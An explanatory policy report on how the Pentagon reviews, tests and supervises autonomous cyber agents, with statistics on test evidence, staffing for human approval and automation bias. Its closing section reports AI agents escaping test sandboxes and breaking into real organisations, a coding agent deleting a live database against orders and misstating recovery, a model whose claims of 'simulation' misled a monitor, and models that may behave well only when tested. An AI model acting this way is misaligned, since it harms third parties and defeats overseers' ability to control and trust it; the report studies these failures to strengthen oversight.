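The clinic's records on Kestrel's fourth server would survive only if the agent recognized them and followed its instruction to stop. Nobody can confirm by inspecting a language model that it will do this, so the commander has to rely on tests and on whoever decided that the tests were good enough. A Pentagon directive specifies who makes that decision and what the tests must cover for missiles and drones that pick their own targets, but it doesn't apply to cyber weapons.

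### How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, which can be a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla. A type of target, such as every tank of one model, doesn't count as a specific group.

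By this definition, an AI agent sent to wipe twelve listed servers would be semi-autonomous, even if it found its own way to them. An agent told to wipe any server running a group's control program would be autonomous, because the order describes a type of target. An order can therefore leave the real decision with the Secretary of Defense and still call for an autonomous weapon.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

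Senior reviewers check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will finish an attack within the intended time and area, and that it will otherwise stop or ask an operator before continuing. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review.

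The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate. Its aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but it contains no figures. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

### The cyberspace exclusion

One line of the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from all of this, without giving a reason. The best public explanation comes from Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, he wrote that the drafters left out autonomous cyber weapons for bureaucratic reasons, not because they thought them unimportant. They expected any new policy on autonomy to struggle in the bureaucracy, and thought that involving everyone with a stake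 in cyber operations would probably leave them with no policy at all. That doesn't explain why the Pentagon kept the exclusion when it rewrote the directive in January 2023.

Other arguments for keeping it are stronger. A cyber tool can become useless within days if the target fixes the flaw it exploits, so a review that takes months could end after the tool has stopped working. Each cyber operation also gets its own approval, whereas a commander can fire an approved missile many times without asking Washington about each shot.

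But approving an operation is different from approving a weapon. An official who reads a concept of operations learns which servers the agent should attack, and may learn nothing about how often it attacks others. The review also needn't delay every operation. Under the directive, a weapon needs no new review if an earlier approval covers it, so the three officials could review an agent once and commanders could use it in many operations. This would work less well if the agent changed every month.

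Deleting the exclusion might not be enough to subject cyber agents to senior review. The directive also exempts autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" (equipment rather than people) in line with the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons. An agent that wipes a server could arguably qualify. It would still need testing and legal review, but the three officials might never see it. Ensuring that they review cyber agents would require changing both provisions.

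### Rules that apply anyway

The Pentagon's acquisition rules and its law-of-war directive, 2311.01, require lawyers to review a weapon before the military acquires it, whether or not Directive 3000.09 applies. The department's *Law of War Manual* says this requirement covers weapons that use cyber capabilities, but that not every cyber capability is a weapon. A program that only copies files probably isn't one. Congress receives quarterly reports on the reviews of cyber weapons.

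The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether its design would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning nobody could aim it at a military target. An agent that attacks listed servers would probably pass, while a worm that damages every machine it reaches probably wouldn't. The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE would be a harder case because it copies itself, so the answer would depend on how well its triggers confine the damage.

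A legal review can't replace testing. A missile isn't unlawful just because it sometimes misses. Lawyers could likewise approve an agent that wipes the wrong server once in a thousand attempts, even though the commander might find that rate unacceptable.

The law-of-war program also governs the people who use the agent. They must follow the law of war in any armed conflict and act consistently with its basic principles in other military operations, which include most cyber operations. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI add that the department's AI systems should be "governable", so that people can switch off one that misbehaves. The principles don't specify who must check this before a cyber agent is released.

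Some of the Pentagon's cyber policies are secret and may contain tests as strict as the directive's. The exclusion therefore shows only that the best-known public review doesn't apply.

### What NSPM-11 adds

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on June 5, 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Despite its lower number, it is nearly eight years newer than NSPM-13, which governs military cyber operations. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers "all AI technologies adopted" by the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, with no exclusion for cyberspace.

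The assurance duty requires these agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that it operates within the law and government policy. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, while robustness includes performing outside the conditions the designers intended. An agent exploring a foreign network needs both, but a test on a familiar network is mainly evidence of reliability.

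Controllability means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. ECHOTRIBBLE would have trouble meeting this definition, because its agents would report little before deleting themselves, and nobody could correct them on an air-gapped network. The Army could argue that the memorandum requires a system "designed to be" controllable and that built-in triggers and time limits are part of such a design, but this argument seems weak when the commander can't find out what the agent did.

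The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority to achieve a lawful objective. "Individuals" presumably means people, which supports the view that an agent is equipment and can't hold delegated authority. But the definition doesn't limit how many choices a person may leave to the agent.

Under the accountability duty, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for "these obligations", which in context are mostly duties to Americans, such as respecting free speech and avoiding unlawful surveillance. If a commander's agent wiped a clinic's records abroad, the commander would have to answer for it under other rules, because this duty wouldn't cover it.

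NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but the order doesn't mention cyber operations, so the Secretary could comply and still exclude cyber agents from the directive. No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December, which suggests that the update is late, since the Pentagon published both the 2012 and 2023 versions. The Pentagon may also have issued an update with restricted access. If it hasn't issued one, the directive still doesn't cover cyber agents.

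Several other documents were due around the same time, including a classified annex, a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and a plan for computing resources that should provide for an AI test range if money is available. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence also had until October 3 to send the White House standard methods for testing national security AI. These methods could matter more for cyber agents than the directive does, but the government may not publish them.

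### The House and Senate drafts

Congress could settle the matter in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The House's provision is in the cyber subcommittee's May draft, which the House Armed Services Committee summarizes in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June.

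| | House subcommittee draft | Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The Pentagon would write requirements for human involvement | The law itself would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", and people could supervise and stop the system |
| Testing | The Pentagon would set requirements according to risk | The law would set criteria, and the Pentagon's operational test office would check performance against adaptive adversaries |
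| Changes to a system | The Pentagon would write rules for "rapid revalidation" | The law would adopt the 2023 review, which requires a new approval after substantial changes |

The House draft leaves most of the substance to the Pentagon, which could adapt its rules quickly but could also make them weak. The Senate draft is more specific and would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. An agent that erased itself and its records would have difficulty meeting these requirements, if the bill covered it. Both drafts also provide for recording AI incidents.

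It is unclear whether either draft would cover cyber agents. The House committee's summary refers to autonomous weapons and to AI that supports or influences decisions on "the employment of force". An agent that shuts down a power station might be using force, but one that deletes a gang's files probably wouldn't be. The summary also calls for revising Directive 3000.09 but doesn't mention its cyberspace exclusion, so the Pentagon might be able to keep that exclusion.

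The Arms Control Association's account of the Senate draft doesn't mention cyber agents either. If the Senate wrote the 2023 review into law along with its exclusions, the gap would be harder to close, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive but not a statute. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's amendment as keeping humans in authority over lethal force, but few cyberattacks are lethal. The dispute over terms extends beyond cyber. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

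Neither draft was law in early December. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its version the following week, 216 to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's. The Washington Sun reported in early December that Congress was considering whether to add stricter controls on chip exports, so the rules on autonomy could change too.

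If Congress passes the Senate's rules, the operational test office may struggle to carry them out. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose an agent takes 3,000 actions in tests, and none of them is a scope overrun, meaning an action outside what the official approved. For simplicity, treat each action as one independent trial. The agent's true overrun rate might be zero, but it might also be 0.1 percent, or one action in every 1,000. An agent with that rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

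0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean record would be even less likely at any higher rate, so statisticians would say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. A quick way to get this figure is to divide three by the number of clean trials.

A rate of 0.1 percent sounds low, but an agent can take many actions in one operation. If it takes 2,000, the chance that all of them stay within the approved scope is:

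0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14

The chance of at least one overrun is therefore about 86 percent, and the average number is two.

This calculation uses the highest overrun rate that is reasonably consistent with the test, not the most likely one. If a reviewer treated every possible rate as equally likely before the test, the clean result would imply a 40 percent chance of an overrun in the next 2,000 actions. That is much lower than 86 percent, but few officials would knowingly accept it for an attack on foreign computers.

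More testing helps, though the numbers grow quickly.

| Clean trials | Highest overrun rate still plausible | Chance of an overrun in 2,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 18% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2% |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1% |

Testers can also count whole operations instead of single actions. About 300 complete practice operations without an overrun would show, with the same confidence, that overruns occur in at most 1 percent of such operations. This figure is often more useful because the Secretary approves operations, not individual commands.

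By this standard, even the most impressive public results are weak evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra breached the AI Security Institute's hardest range in all 12 attempts, but a model that failed 22 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same. The institute also measured whether the model could get in, not whether it would stay away from unapproved machines. The model's quickest run cost $50, so 300 runs at that price would cost $15,000, but building enough realistic networks for them would probably cost far more.

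#### Trials that aren't independent

The calculation assumes that each trial provides fresh evidence. But an agent that understands its orders correctly at the start of an operation will probably behave well throughout it. If the 3,000 actions came from ten practice operations of 300 actions each, the testers might have closer to ten pieces of evidence than 3,000. Even if all ten operations were clean, 26 percent of operations could still include an overrun.

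Overruns also tend to cluster in real operations. For example, an agent that wrongly decides a bank belongs to the enemy might wipe forty of its servers. Clustering could make the chance of at least one overrun lower than 86 percent, but the damage would be much worse when one happened. Reviewers should ask for the size of the worst overrun as well as the number of overruns, and should treat logging in to an unlisted server differently from deleting its data.

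Developers can also mishandle a bad result by counting trials of the old version as evidence for the new one. If the agent attacks the wrong server in its 2,999th trial and the developers fix the fault, the count for the new version starts at zero, although the earlier 2,998 trials still give some reason for optimism.

#### Adding a limit outside the model

Limits outside the model can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the agent attempts an overrun in 0.1 percent of its actions, and a gateway blocks 99 percent of those attempts. The rate of actual overruns falls to 0.001 percent, and the chance of at least one overrun in 2,000 actions falls from 86 percent to 2 percent.

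This assumes that the gateway blocks the agent's mistakes as reliably as any others, which is false if the agent and the gateway rely on the same outdated list. Testers should also record how often the agent attempts an overrun, including attempts the gateway stops, because they need both figures to estimate the risk.

### Why foreign networks differ from test ranges

The builders of a test range know what every machine on it does, so they can count a mistake if the agent attacks a simulated clinic. On a real foreign network, the agent and its commander may both be unaware that a machine belongs to a clinic, so the range can test only for mistakes that someone thought to include.

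Even a small difference between the two can make a perfect test score misleading. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on the kinds of machine in the range, but one in a hundred foreign machines is of a kind the range lacked, such as a medical records system sold only in that country. If the agent wrongly attacks one in ten of those, its overrun rate is again 0.1 percent, and another million trials on the same range would not reveal the problem.

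People on foreign networks can also change them before or during an attack. An administrator might move a website onto a server that morning, or restart the server halfway through the attack. Defenders might set up a decoy on a hospital's computer that looks like the group's control server, or plant text with false new orders for the agent. Simulated defenders can try such tricks, which is one reason the RAND study called for tests with active defenders, but they will mostly try the ones their own side has thought of.

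The agent may behave differently because it is being tested. AI developers have reported that some language models can recognize a test, and a model that behaves well only during tests would look safer than it is. Testers can reduce this problem by making the range more realistic.

Ranges are still good at showing that an agent isn't ready, since an agent that attacks the clinic on the range should not be used near a real clinic. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that an agent is ready. Commanders can get better evidence by using the agent first where the real network is well known and mistakes are reversible. For an attack abroad, they could send it to explore the network without any means of causing an effect, then have analysts check which servers it would have attacked. This doesn't work on an air-gapped network if nobody can get the results back, and even exploring risks detection.

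### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version tested. A new version might be better at finding servers but worse at following instructions. Changes to the written instructions, the tools or the format of orders can also alter an agent's behavior, even if the model stays the same.

Directive 3000.09 has sensible rules for modified weapons, although they don't bind cyber agents. Changes made after a weapon's first operational tests need appropriate testing to confirm that its critical safety features still work. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

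Some of the directive's detail suits older software better than language models. The directive tells testers to look for new "operating states" and for changes in how a system moves from one state to another. Engineers can list the states of a missile's guidance system, such as searching and tracking. They can't make a comparable list for a language model, so testers can't confine their work to the part that changed.

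ECHOTRIBBLE complicates testing further because it rebuilds itself for each device. Even if testers approved the copy on the laptop, ECHOTRIBBLE might write a new one for a tablet they had never seen. If the agent can also rewrite the part that causes damage, the test record covers very little of what will run on the target.

The rules can't simply forbid changes to an agent. Officials will be under pressure to update quickly, since NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models rapidly and the House draft calls for rapid revalidation. An old model can also be dangerous, for instance if attackers have learned how to fool it. Directive 3000.09 requires proof that a weapon's developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

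Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If an agency enforces this, a supplier can't quietly replace the model just before an operation. The commander could then name one version in the order and keep it until the operation ends, while testers test the next one.

How much to retest should depend on what the agent can do. A few thousand automated tests might be enough for an agent that blocks addresses on the Army's own network, since an administrator can undo a mistake. An agent that deletes data abroad should probably go through the full set of practice operations again whenever it gets a new model. If the gateway and the list of permitted effects haven't changed, their test results are still valid, which is another reason to put as many limits as possible outside the model.

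### Qualifying agents as the Army qualifies people

The military already has a job qualification process for members of its cyber teams. Before they can do the job unsupervised, they must demonstrate a list of tasks to someone who checks each one. Army Cyber Command treats its defensive agents somewhat like new recruits, starting them in a sandbox and checking their work.

Job qualification would be a useful model for agents because it ties permission to particular tasks. An agent might qualify to sort alerts in June and to isolate computers in September, without ever qualifying to delete anything. Qualification would also give an approving official a record of the tasks, the agent's version and who checked the work.

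But the process relies on assumptions about people. An operator who can explain why she left one hospital's server alone will probably recognize the next hospital, even if its software is different, but an agent may pass the first test and fail the second for no apparent reason. A person also stays roughly the same after qualifying, while an updated agent is in some respects a new candidate. And every copy of an agent has the same blind spots.

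An agent should therefore have to pass many varied versions of each task, including some that its developers have never seen. The official who signs its qualification should belong to a different office from the team that built it and the team that wants to use it. For an offensive agent, the official should also write down what the tests left out, such as medical software used only in the target country, so that the Secretary can decide whether to accept that risk.

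## Supervising an agent while it operates

Some of an agent's mistakes will appear only during the operation, however thorough the tests. Whether a supervisor can prevent damage from them depends on how much she can see and how quickly she can act.

### Three arrangements

With a human "in the loop", the agent proposes each action and waits for a person to approve it. With a human "on the loop", the agent acts without asking, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can step in after launch.

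| Arrangement | Information | Time | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The proposed action, the reason for it and the steps that led to it | The agent has to be able to wait | Grows with the number of requests |
| A person watches and can stop the agent | A live view that a person can follow | The harm has to develop more slowly than the person reacts | At least one attentive person for every few agents |
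| Nobody can step in | Everything that matters, before launch | None after launch | None during the operation, but more planners and testers before it |

An approver needs to see the agent's earlier steps because actions that look harmless individually can add up to serious damage. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an article by the AI security company Irregular, recommends controls on whole sequences of actions for the same reason.

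A supervisor watching an agent can stop it in time only if harm builds up gradually. Suppose an agent takes one action every six seconds. If its supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake and ten more to send a stop command, the agent completes five more actions. At three actions a second, it would complete 90. If the mistake is a command to wipe a server, the supervisor will probably be too late at either speed.

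The U.S. military has decades of experience with weapons that can fire without an operator's approval. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis combat system and the Patriot missile among them. In March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had misidentified as a missile, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the U.S. Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, so having people at the controls did little to prevent the mistake.

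ARI also argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military fields a system. If developers built an agent that never pauses, a supervisor can't make it wait for an answer. ECHOTRIBBLE's minimal reporting rules out close supervision from the start, but on a hostile network, every message to a supervisor gives defenders another chance to find the agent.

### What officials have said

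The firmest public promise is still Novotny's statement in an April 2026 interview that Cyber Command would never release a tool with no human in the loop. Axios reported at the time that the command was testing several levels of oversight but had ruled out full autonomy. By September, according to Matishak, Ronzelle Green had replaced Novotny as chief AI officer, and Novotny's statement does not bind Green.

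According to DefenseScoop, Lieutenant General Eubank said in August that humans were responsible for all risk, but he limited this to "right now, today", and his staff were still debating which risks an agent might be responsible for. Army Cyber Command already had 17 teams searching the Pentagon's network daily, at least some of them made up of agents. If one person supervised all 17 and spent three minutes on each, checking them all would take 51 minutes.

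According to DefenseScoop, by October the command had allowed agents trained in a sandbox onto the Army's part of the network and was looking at how to loosen their guardrails. Eubank said that all work was still "safeguarded human-in-the-loop", but Ceder adds that a governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. For now, people watch the agents perform routine tasks, and each team of agents checks in with its human team daily.

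This sounds more like watching the agent than approving each action. An agent that took 600 actions an hour would take 14,400 between daily check-ins. People can't easily review that much work afterward, either. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Rechecking a tenth of that work at the officer's pace would take about 18 days.

Eubank's statements are fairly good evidence of how the Army supervises its defensive agents today, but weaker evidence of how it would supervise an attack, because the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to need very little oversight. The Army can hold both positions while ECHOTRIBBLE is a prototype, but commanders who want to use it will have to say what "human in the loop" means.

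### How many people it takes to approve every action

Suppose an agent sends 600 approval requests an hour, and a person needs 90 seconds to read and answer each one:

600 × 90 seconds = 54,000 seconds = 15 hours

Each hour of operation therefore creates 15 hours of reading, enough to occupy 15 people without pause.

In practice, 15 approvers would be too few, because requests arrive unevenly and a team with no spare time never clears a backlog. If approvers are busy 80 percent of the time, the commander needs 19 on duty. Keeping 19 seats filled day and night takes about 91 people, if each is available 35 hours a week after leave and training. Supervising one agent would therefore take more than twice as many people as a traditional Cyber Protection Team has.

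Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). If one in ten had used such an agent for ten hours, approving the agents' actions would have taken 120,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 70 people.

The command would struggle to find them. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2026, the chairman, Roger Wicker, said cyber operators were working overtime and that the military wasn't ready to produce replacements. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat, said attrition remained high (transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026).

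A commander with too few approvers will probably use them anyway. Three people could keep up with 600 requests an hour by spending 18 seconds on each, or one person by spending six seconds, and in both cases the log would list a human approval for every action.

Reducing the number of requests would be better. If the agent could take routine steps within firm limits and needed approval for only 2 percent of its actions, it would send 12 requests an hour. One person could spend three minutes on each and still have time to think. Control over the other 588 actions would depend on the limits and on the tests the agent had passed.

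### Why approval can become a formality

Even with enough staff, people tend to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them properly, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it missed the problem 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, even though other instruments showed the error.

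Students may be easier to mislead than professionals, but experience protects people only partly. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 percent and 20 percent.

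When an agent rarely makes mistakes, the approver is more likely to miss the ones it makes, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a certain kind of object. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

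Suppose one in every 1,000 of the agent's requests is bad. Each of the 15 approvers handles 320 requests in an eight-hour shift, so she sees a bad one about every three shifts. Over a full day, the approvers together see about 14. If they miss 30 percent, they approve about four bad actions a day. This estimate is rough because reading a request is different from searching an image. The 30 percent may also be too low, because bad requests are ten times rarer than the objects were in the image searches.

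Hospitals have a related problem, alarm fatigue, in which staff who get too many warnings stop paying attention to them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were unhelpful, so overriding them was often reasonable. But a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit.

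For a tired approver, approving every request is an easier habit than refusing every request, because refusing holds up the operation and annoys the commander. Other operators may reject good requests because they distrust the agent. Dotterrer and colleagues describe a "trust deficit" that comes from being unable to see how an AI system reached a decision.

An approval rate of 99.9 percent can't show whether approvers are paying attention, because either an excellent agent or a careless approver could produce it. Supervisors can find out by planting bad requests, much as airports add fake images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners check. An approver's review is a meaningful check if she catches 48 of 50 planted requests, but not if she catches only 20. The planted requests must have no way of reaching the real target.

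Another remedy is to show the approver the evidence first and have her identify the target before she sees the agent's answer. This probably makes her judgment more independent, but if each review takes three minutes instead of 90 seconds, the number of approvers needed rises from 15 to 30. The remedy is practical only if approval requests are rare.

### When the decision should return to a person

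An agent that seldom asks for human approval must do so at the right moments. The order can list events that suspend the agent's permission to cause effects until a person renews it.

An agent may encounter a type of target the Secretary did not consider. Suppose the Secretary has approved attacks on any office server running a hostile group's control program, and the agent finds the program on a computer that runs a water plant's pumps. Disabling that computer has very different consequences from disabling an office server. The order should list the types of machine the Secretary had in mind. If the agent can't classify a machine, it should treat it as a new type of target.

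A loss of communications is the easiest event for software to detect. If the agent receives no signal for a set period, such as 15 minutes, it should cause no further effects. Defenders can then halt the attack by cutting the connection, even if they don't know the agent is there, but this drawback is usually acceptable. On an air-gapped network, where loss of contact is part of the plan, the Secretary has to decide before launch whether the agent may act while out of contact.

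Software can recognize an unexpected effect only if the plan specifies the expected one. The plan might predict that one server will stop responding within a minute and that neighboring servers will keep working. If three neighboring servers also stop responding, the agent should pause. The agent may be unable to detect that a bank across town has lost its payment system, so analysts should watch for such effects from outside.

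The agent is least likely to notice a change in the political situation. For example, the target country's government might agree to arrest the group's leaders, and the agent would see no sign of it on the group's servers. Someone in Washington has to know that the operation is under way and whom to call. The commander has to be able to reach the agent, which is a good reason to require regular renewals of its permission.

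When the agent returns a decision to a person, she may have been thinking about something else. She needs a short message explaining what the Secretary approved, what has changed and how long she has to respond. If she doesn't respond in time, the agent should treat her silence as a refusal. Some decisions, such as whether to act against a new type of target, should go back to whoever approved the operation instead. Planners should also count how often the agent pauses in rehearsals, because an agent that pauses forty times a night will recreate the alarm fatigue that the list was meant to prevent.

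### What a stop command can't undo

A stop command that reaches the agent prevents its next action, but it doesn't restore a wiped disk or bring back the patients a hospital turned away while its records were down. An undo function like the one planned for Project Griffin would rarely work on a foreign network.

Software that spreads is the hardest to stop. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010 after copies began appearing across the internet, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Twilight of the human hacker*. Nobody could recall the copies or reverse the discovery. The code was set to stop spreading, but not until June 2012.

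NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, did far more damage. It reached companies around the world within hours, and the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The White House later estimated the total damage at $10 billion. By the time anyone understood what was happening, a stop command would have prevented very little of the damage.

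A stop command that reaches most copies of an agent may still achieve little if the rest keep spreading. Suppose an agent starts on one machine, and every minute each copy copies itself to one new machine. After ten minutes there are 1,024 copies. If a stop command then reaches 90 percent of them, about 102 are left, and they will be back to 1,024 in less than three and a half minutes, assuming the agent doesn't run out of vulnerable machines.

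Before launch, planners should estimate how much harm the agent could do between its first mistake and when a stop command takes effect. If the agent changes one server and then waits, the harm may be limited to that server. If it copies itself across a network and rarely reports back, some copies may never receive the stop command, so the Secretary should decide whether to approve it on the assumption that nobody could intervene.

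## Responding when an agent exceeds its approved scope

Suppose the Secretary of Defense approves an operation to disable "servers that support" Kestrel, the fictional group that attacks American water utilities, while avoiding "unnecessary harm to civilian services". Kestrel rents space on a server in a neutral country, and the agent disables it. That server also assigns ships to cranes at the country's largest port, which can't unload anything for the next 30 hours. Nobody at Cyber Command meant to disrupt the port, and their response in the next few hours will affect how much harm follows and whether anyone learns why it happened.

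No military appears to have acknowledged that one of its agents exceeded its approved scope. The best evidence comes from AI developers and a government laboratory, whose agents broke into or tried to break into other people's computers during tests in 2026.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models were supposed to solve hacking exercises without internet access. They got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. Hugging Face was the first to notice, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were.

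An alert led OpenAI to investigate on July 19. By then, the agents were also taking over one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used other people's accounts on four other services.

The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organizations, beginning in April. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, so Claude attacked the real company. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real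 systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes sustained action by its agents against real people and organizations during a routine test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Cyber Daily, and AISI opened an investigation within an hour of noticing. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical report quoted in Willison (2026).

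An earlier case involved a system the agent was allowed to use. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to change nothing. The agent also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

### What to do, and in what order

| Step | In the port case | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the overrun | Notice that a port has stopped working and check whether the agent caused it | Operators and analysts |
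| Stop the agent | Halt it, along with every other agent running the same version | Anyone on the team |
| Preserve the logs | Copy the gateway's records, the agent's instructions and its exact version | Operators |
| Tell the approval authority | Call the Secretary's office with whatever is known | The commander |
| Assess the harm | Find out which cargo and which people the outage affects | Intelligence analysts |
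| Inform those affected | Give the port what it needs to restore the server | The Secretary, with the State Department |
| Investigate | Establish why the agent chose that server | An office outside the chain of command |
| Decide whether the approval stands | Cancel it, narrow it or renew it | The Secretary |

The first two steps depend on someone recognizing a warning and having the power to act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams had seen disallowed internet access in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what that meant. They fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests, and agents were inside Hugging Face within days.

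OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That wait is too long for an offensive operation, because an agent that acts every six seconds would take 300 more actions in that time. Operators should pause the agent first and investigate afterward.

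Operators should also pause the agent's other copies, which share its faults. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, before it knew how many incidents there were. A commander might have to keep one copy running because lives depend on it, but someone should have to sign a written approval for that decision.

Quick repairs can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt a shared software service that its agents had been using to exchange notes, it also cleared the notes. Hugging Face kept a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to run a freely downloadable model on its own machines. Cyber Command should have such a model ready too.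 An agent designed to erase itself, like those the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE, would first need to save a record somewhere else.

The commander should call the Secretary's office without waiting for a full explanation, partly because the overrun may affect the deadline for notifying Congress. The first estimate of the harm will probably be too low anyway. In its first search, Anthropic missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, and found it only while gathering records for outside reviewers. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to September 9.

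Informing the victim is harder for a military than for a company. Anthropic told the affected organizations three days after identifying all three incidents, which would be a long wait for a closed port. But telling the port anything could expose the operation and the tool. A technical warning that doesn't name the attacker might get the cranes moving, yet the neutral country would have to guess who was responsible and might blame a neighbor. The Secretary should send the repair information immediately and ask the President whether to admit responsibility.

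The investigators should be careful with the agent's own account. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because Claude had written that its surroundings were simulated. By September Anthropic had concluded it shouldn't have relied on those statements. Its researchers replayed parts of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 had published the malicious software, and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's written reasoning also led one of Anthropic's automated monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

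Both companies brought in METR, an independent evaluation group. For a secret operation, an inspector general with the right clearances could do the same job.

The Secretary approved the attack on the understanding that the agent could tell a Kestrel server from one belonging to a port. That turned out to be wrong, so this approval and any other that relies on the same version of the agent should lapse until the Secretary renews them. OpenAI's restart in July shows why fixing the known flaw isn't enough if nobody has explained the behavior.

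### How far the tests bear on military use

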